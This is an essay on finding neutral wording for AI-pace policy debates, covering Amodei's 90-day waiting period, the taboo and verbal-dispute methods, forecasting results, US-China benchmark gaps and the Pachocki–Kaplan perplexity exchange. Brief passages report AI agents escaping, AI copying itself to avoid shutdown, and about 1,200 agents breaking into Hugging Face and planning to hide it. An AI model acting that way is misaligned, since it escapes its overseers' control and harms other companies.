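Competitors are generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, under a rule that goes back to a 1961 case about railroads and truckers. Amodei's proposal for legislation is therefore fairly safe under antitrust law. A private deal among labs to respect the same capability limits, which is closer to what Altman and Brockman suggested, would be riskier. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that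 safety work needn't wait for a waiver. That is true of testing a model or delaying its release, which a lab can do alone. But a lab that delays only on condition that its competitors do the same is making the kind of agreement that antitrust law covers, whether it calls the result a pause or a pace.

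## Wordings that both sides could accept

By December 2026, a senator deciding whether to vote for Amodei's 90-day waiting period could have heard people call it a pause, a speed limit and regulatory capture. She could not have learned from these names what the wait would achieve or what its drawbacks would be. Philosophers and forecasters have developed several ways to identify what people disagree about when they use different names for the same thing, and most are simple enough to use in a hearing.

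### Taking the word away

The simplest method is to argue without the disputed word, as Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). He borrows the rule from the party game Taboo, in which a player has to make a partner guess a word without saying it or using obvious clues. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If neither may say "sound", Albert has to say that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry that nobody hears it, and they no longer disagree.

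The method can also reveal a disagreement between people who use the same word. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists, if asked whether there would be artificial intelligence within thirty years, would say yes and congratulate each other on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see, without words like "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected very different things. Senators who all want "safe AI" could try the same exercise.

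Yudkowsky warns against replacing the banned word with a synonym or a new term. Someone who swaps "pause" for "slowdown" still has to say who would stop doing what, and when they could start again. Some people find this hard even when they have a good point, so struggling to restate a claim doesn't mean an opponent has lost the argument.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), turned the idea into a test. The Australian philosopher calls a dispute verbal if the parties disagree about a subject only because they disagree about what some word means. To find out whether a dispute is verbal:

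1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of their original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

Giving up a disputed word can show whether two people disagree about anything besides the word. If they disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer, they can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else astronomers know about it.

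People who argue about whether the United States and China are in an AI race may disagree about the facts or only about the word. Krishnamoorthi told a House committee that China was making an all-out push for AGI, and Chan told the same committee that China wasn't trying to build AGI. They would still disagree if neither used the word "race". But two officials might agree that China mainly wants AI in its factories, that it would like to lead, and that several countries could prosper at once, and differ only over whether to call this a race or a competition.

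A related technique, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, splits a word into its senses. Suppose a company says its model is safe and a critic says it isn't. They could define "safe-1" as refusing to help with weapons and "safe-2" as accepting an order to shut down. If they agree that the model is safe-1 and that nobody has tested whether it is safe-2, they don't disagree about the model. They may still disagree about whether the company should release it before someone runs the second test, which is a more useful argument.

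The test has an exception, because some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express them. Chalmers suggests "good" as an example. A person who thinks it is simply wrong to risk other people's lives without asking them may not be able to put this in other words, but that doesn't make her objection empty.

Calling a dispute verbal can also be a tactic. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that people who diagnose a dispute as merely verbal imply that everyone should drop it. Sometimes the dispute is worth continuing. Chalmers points out that a community's decision about whether an act counts as "torture" or "terrorism" can greatly change how people treat that act. Under Trump's executive order, a state can lose broadband money if officials find its AI law "onerous". The state needs those officials to say what "onerous" means, because banning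 the word from the conversation wouldn't remove it from the order.

### Would the other side sign it?

A description of a policy is more likely to be fair if the policy's supporters and opponents would both accept it. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1960 that debaters should state an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before replying. Supporters and opponents of a bill can use a similar method to describe it. Each side writes a description, the other crosses out whatever it objects to, and they continue until both would sign the same text.

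Both sides might accept a wording like this for Amodei's waiting period: "A lab that trains a model much more capable than its earlier ones may not use that model to make later ones more capable for the next 60 to 90 days." David Sacks could agree that this describes the proposal accurately and still think the proposal is a bad idea. The phrase "much more capable" needs a definition, but neither side gains from leaving it vague.

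Some lawyers already work roughly like this. Joe Khawam, the former State Department lawyer who called the race frame incomplete, now works at the Law Reform Institute, which, according to Roll Call, focuses on having opposing stakeholders draft legislation together. The weakness of this method is that the two sides can settle on vague wording, such as "responsible development", and so agree on very little.

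Some claims can't be worded in a way both sides would accept, such as whether the wait would reduce danger, since that is what they disagree about. A pollster can instead tell respondents that supporters say the wait would give researchers time to find dangerous behaviour, and that opponents say it would let Chinese labs catch up. As in the experiments with competing frames, people who read both views are likely to fall back on principles they already hold. This makes the poll fairer, although giving both arguments a sentence of the same length can make a weak one look as good as a strong one.

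### Eight weeks without slogans

Plain wording does not guarantee agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

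The organisers gave both groups an exact question to argue about by defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The discussion contributed little to even that small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after GPT-4.

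Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. The worried group's final estimate for extinction or collapse by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. But when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave a median of 40 percent and the sceptics 30. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

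Many of the sceptics found their own estimates of the risk worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of most people dying in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. A word like "doomer" is therefore misleading in policy debates, because it suggests that only one group sees a danger.

The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 percentage points. But the sceptics usually distrusted long theoretical arguments and said they would respond to demonstrations. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembles what they had in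 mind. If the institute asked the same 22 people again, it could learn whether the sceptics respond to demonstrations as they said they would.

The original report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), refers to its "limits", which is fair. The project shows that two groups can define their terms, understand each other and still disagree. It can't show how much the careful wording helped, because no comparable group spent eight weeks arguing without it.

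Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on other subjects report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of those surveyed said that beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent gave complicated answers. One said the studies had shown when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. These are self-reports, and scholars who agree to work with a rival may be unusually open-minded. They can also often run an experiment to see who was right, which the forecasters can't do for the year 2100.

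Members of the public sometimes move much further. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people and give them briefing material with arguments on both sides. The participants then talk in moderated groups, question experts and take the survey again. When Stanford researchers brought 523 American voters together near Dallas in 2019, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79 to 40 percent. The balanced wording can explain only part of that change, because participants also had new facts, access to experts and several days of civil discussion.

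Stanford's researchers have since used the method for AI, in a 2023 online forum for Meta with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. That forum dealt mainly with how chatbots should behave. A deliberative poll on Amodei's waiting period would be more useful to Congress, and writing the briefing material would be a good test of whether the two sides can agree on a description.

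### "Slowing down means losing the race to China"

This slogan combines several claims, some easier to check than others. A speaker who can't use "slowing down", "losing" or "race" has to say who is ahead, by how much and on what measure, how long American labs would wait, whether Chinese labs would wait too, and how the United States would be worse off if its lead disappeared.

American companies have the most capable models that anyone can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match the scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, which is the three-month gap people quote. But the gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November. The other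 29 days are the time that passed after the release, and a new Chinese model could shrink the gap overnight.

Even 64 days may be an overestimate. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. On the index it cites, Kimi scored 55, above Fable 5.1's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5's 58.

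The American lead is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. By comparison, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026.

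The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

The length of the wait is easier to estimate, because Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. As in the earlier example, a 90-day wait might delay research by only 30 days if people keep working with the older models, but it would delay research by the full 90 if AI did the research and the older models were too weak to contribute. The table shows how many waits would use up each lead if Chinese labs kept their present speed, counting a month as 30 days.

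| Measure of the lead | Lead | Waits needed if each costs 30 days | Waits needed if each costs 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at Kimi's weights release | 64 days | 3 | 1 |
| Raschka, on 3 December | 93 days | 4 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, average on its general index | 4 months | 4 | 2 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 6 or 7 | 2 or 3 |

The slogan is therefore roughly right if AI does nearly all AI research and only Americans wait, but it is wrong about a single wait while people still do much of the research.

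Chinese labs that copy American models would also slow down if American labs released fewer of them, but Amodei's wait would still let a lab sell its new model. A Chinese lab that got access could then use the model for research while the company that built it couldn't. Anyone who supports the wait should also want strict controls on access, or a Chinese promise to wait as well.

What the United States would lose from a shorter lead depends on what the lead is for. In cybersecurity, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. That model was half a year behind, so a lead doesn't keep a country safe from attack. It only gives defenders more time to make repairs, and a shorter lead gives them less. For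 a company selling office software, losing a month of the lead means losing some sales. For someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others, that month could decide which country rules.

### What the gaps leave out

All of these figures compare models that people outside the labs can use. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American lab keeps a model to itself for two months and a Chinese lab releases its model immediately, the real American lead is two months longer than it appears. The lead would be shorter than it appears if the Chinese lab were the one holding its model back. Leaving out private models is a serious omission here, because the waiting period is about what labs do with models internally.

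The figures also make no distinction between "open-weight" and "Chinese". China has closed models too, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December. Among models that anyone can download, China was ahead by about three months. Someone who wants American technology to spread around the world might therefore say that the United States is already behind.

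Test scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If two countries had equally good models but one could run seven times as many copies, they would not be equally strong.

A fair restatement of the slogan might be: "In late 2026 the best American models were about two to seven months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight ones, depending on the test and the date. If only American labs had to wait 90 days after each major advance, they might lose the shorter leads after one to four waits, and defenders would then have less time to repair their software." A supporter and an opponent of the wait could both accept this, and then argue about how much of the lead each wait would use up and what to do about China.

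People who want AI companies to stop should also have to replace their metaphors with specific claims. Jacob Coxon wrote that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Without the metaphor, he would have to say how likely a catastrophe is if the labs continue, over what period, and how much waiting would reduce that chance. Nobody can look these numbers up as Raschka looked up Kimi's score, and the forecasters' 0.12 and 20 percent were judgments. A debate that admits only measured quantities will therefore favour the people worried about China, because their subject can be scored. Senators should ask both sides for numbers but shouldn't assume that the side with more of them has the stronger case.

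### Substitutes and what they lose

Speakers need shorter wordings than these restatements. The substitutes below describe roughly the same things as the loaded words without taking a side, but each leaves out something the original conveyed.

| Loaded word | Possible substitute | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|
| race | "competition with China over" chips, sales, weapons or AGI, whichever the speaker means | The urgency, which would be justified if a short lead could become permanent |
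| progress | "models can now do" a named task | The connection with better lives, which is sometimes real |
| innovation | new products, discoveries, investment or market share | The inventions nobody can name yet, which a rule might also prevent |
| safety | protection against a named harm, such as help with biological weapons | Harms that nobody has thought of, and a goal that everyone shares |
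| doomer | "someone who thinks AI is at least 10 percent likely to cause extinction", or whatever figure applies | A name for a movement with its own funders, friendships and programme |
| pause | "a 90-day halt to" a named activity, with the condition for restarting | Brevity, and the possibility of stopping before anyone knows for how long |

Replacing "safety" with specific terms loses more meaning than replacing any of the other words. A law that listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud would be clear, but it wouldn't cover a danger that researchers discover next year. A legislator can keep "safety" in the law's statement of purpose and name particular harms in its requirements.

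Replacing "doomer" with a probability works for a single belief, but one probability can't describe the view of someone who expects disaster only if governments do nothing. "Pessimist" and "optimist" are no better, because both fit a campaigner who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone but that countries will agree not to build it.

### Perplexity

Numbers seem like the obvious neutral language. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the labs base their shared limits partly on a number called perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him: "We must establish a stopping point."

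Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. If the model gives the correct fragment a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. In natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Nobody could predict from those two numbers that the first model wrote passable essays and the later one proved theorems.

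OpenAI gave away useful information by publishing its figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them anyway and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki's essay twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

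The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable because of its later training. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 is worse for Pachocki. An agreed limit of 0.89 among labs would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores depend on an index that a competitor of OpenAI designed, but few people who have used these models would dispute that o1 was better than GPT-4o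 at hard problems.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could manipulate the figure by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. For example, a lab close to the limit could train its next model on less code, so that the model did badly on a test made of code while improving at other things. The third is that labs facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, so the limit could increase risk.

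Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so the numbers cannot be compared directly. Outsiders can see whether each lab is improving, but not which is ahead. Evaluators working inside both labs could check the figures. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan suggested this, while OpenAI's two essays on the subject did not mention outside checks.

Choosing which number to limit can favour one side, just as choosing a word can. A limit on loss would constrain labs that rely on pretraining sooner than labs that rely on reinforcement learning. It would also let a company announce that it was "within the limit" while its models became much more capable, which would make that phrase loaded too.

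Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear, but less exact. Two honest people can calculate the same loss from the same test, but they might disagree about whether an AI "performed" research that a person had planned and checked.

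The exchange still went better than most arguments about pace. Pachocki's proposal was precise enough for Kaplan to find counterexamples such as GPT-4.5, which he couldn't have done if the proposal had only called for a "balanced rate". Both companies also published data they had kept secret.

### Reasons to refuse

The linguist George Lakoff would doubt that people can find neutral wording. In *Don't Think of an Elephant!* (2004) he argued that people understand every political issue through frames, and that denying a frame brings it to mind, just as the title makes readers think of an elephant. His best-known example was "tax relief", which presents taxes as an affliction. Democrats who offered their own version of tax relief had accepted that idea, so Lakoff advised them to use frames that expressed their own values.

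Research on AI partly supports him. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They conclude that frames limit what people believe and do about AI, including whether they want to speed it up or slow it down. They also conclude that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames.

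Lakoff is right that no description covers everything. "A lab may not use the model for 60 to 90 days" makes a reader think about time and not about who owns the labs, so someone who wants to nationalise them could fairly complain. But to be useful, a wording only has to leave open the question that people are currently trying to answer. Describing the waiting period as "90 days" does this, unlike calling it a "delay" or a "precaution".

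A second problem is that new words pick up the old judgments. In 1994 Steven Pinker called this the euphemism treadmill: people replace an insulting word with a polite one, their attitude stays the same, and the polite word becomes an insult too. If "pacing" comes to mean giving in to China, its supporters will need another word in a few years. This is why Yudkowsky tells people to describe things instead of renaming them. Descriptions hold up better, since it is hard to turn "may not use the model for 90 days" into an insult. But journalists need something short for a headline, so they will soon shorten the description to a label like "the 90-day rule", which can pick up the same judgments.

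Flat wording can also hide a real danger, as "pacification" did. "The system took actions outside its instructions" could describe an AI that sent an email too early or the 1,200 agents that broke into Hugging Face. "Strategic competition" could describe a quarrel over tariffs or preparations for a war over Taiwan. Writers can avoid this by being specific, which often makes a sentence more alarming. "About 1,200 agents broke into another company's computers and planned how to hide it" contains no loaded terms, and it alarms people because of what the agents did.

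The hardest objection to answer is that advocates benefit from loaded language. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) complains that the simple story that China is sure to catch up gets a wider audience than a complicated one about economics. A campaigner who replaces "the race with China" with a paragraph about benchmark gaps will lose listeners to a rival who keeps the phrase. Precision can also break up alliances. More than a thousand employees signed a letter about pacing AI, and some of them might not have signed one that specified 14 days or two years.

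Campaigners are therefore unlikely to give up their most persuasive words, and it may be unreasonable to expect them to. Other people can insist on plainer ones. A pollster can show a question to both sides before asking it, and committee staff can summarise a bill in terms that its opponents accept. In many American states, officials write the titles of ballot measures, and opponents can go to court if they think a title is slanted. Congressional hearings have no such rule, so a chairman can choose a title like "Winning the AI Race".
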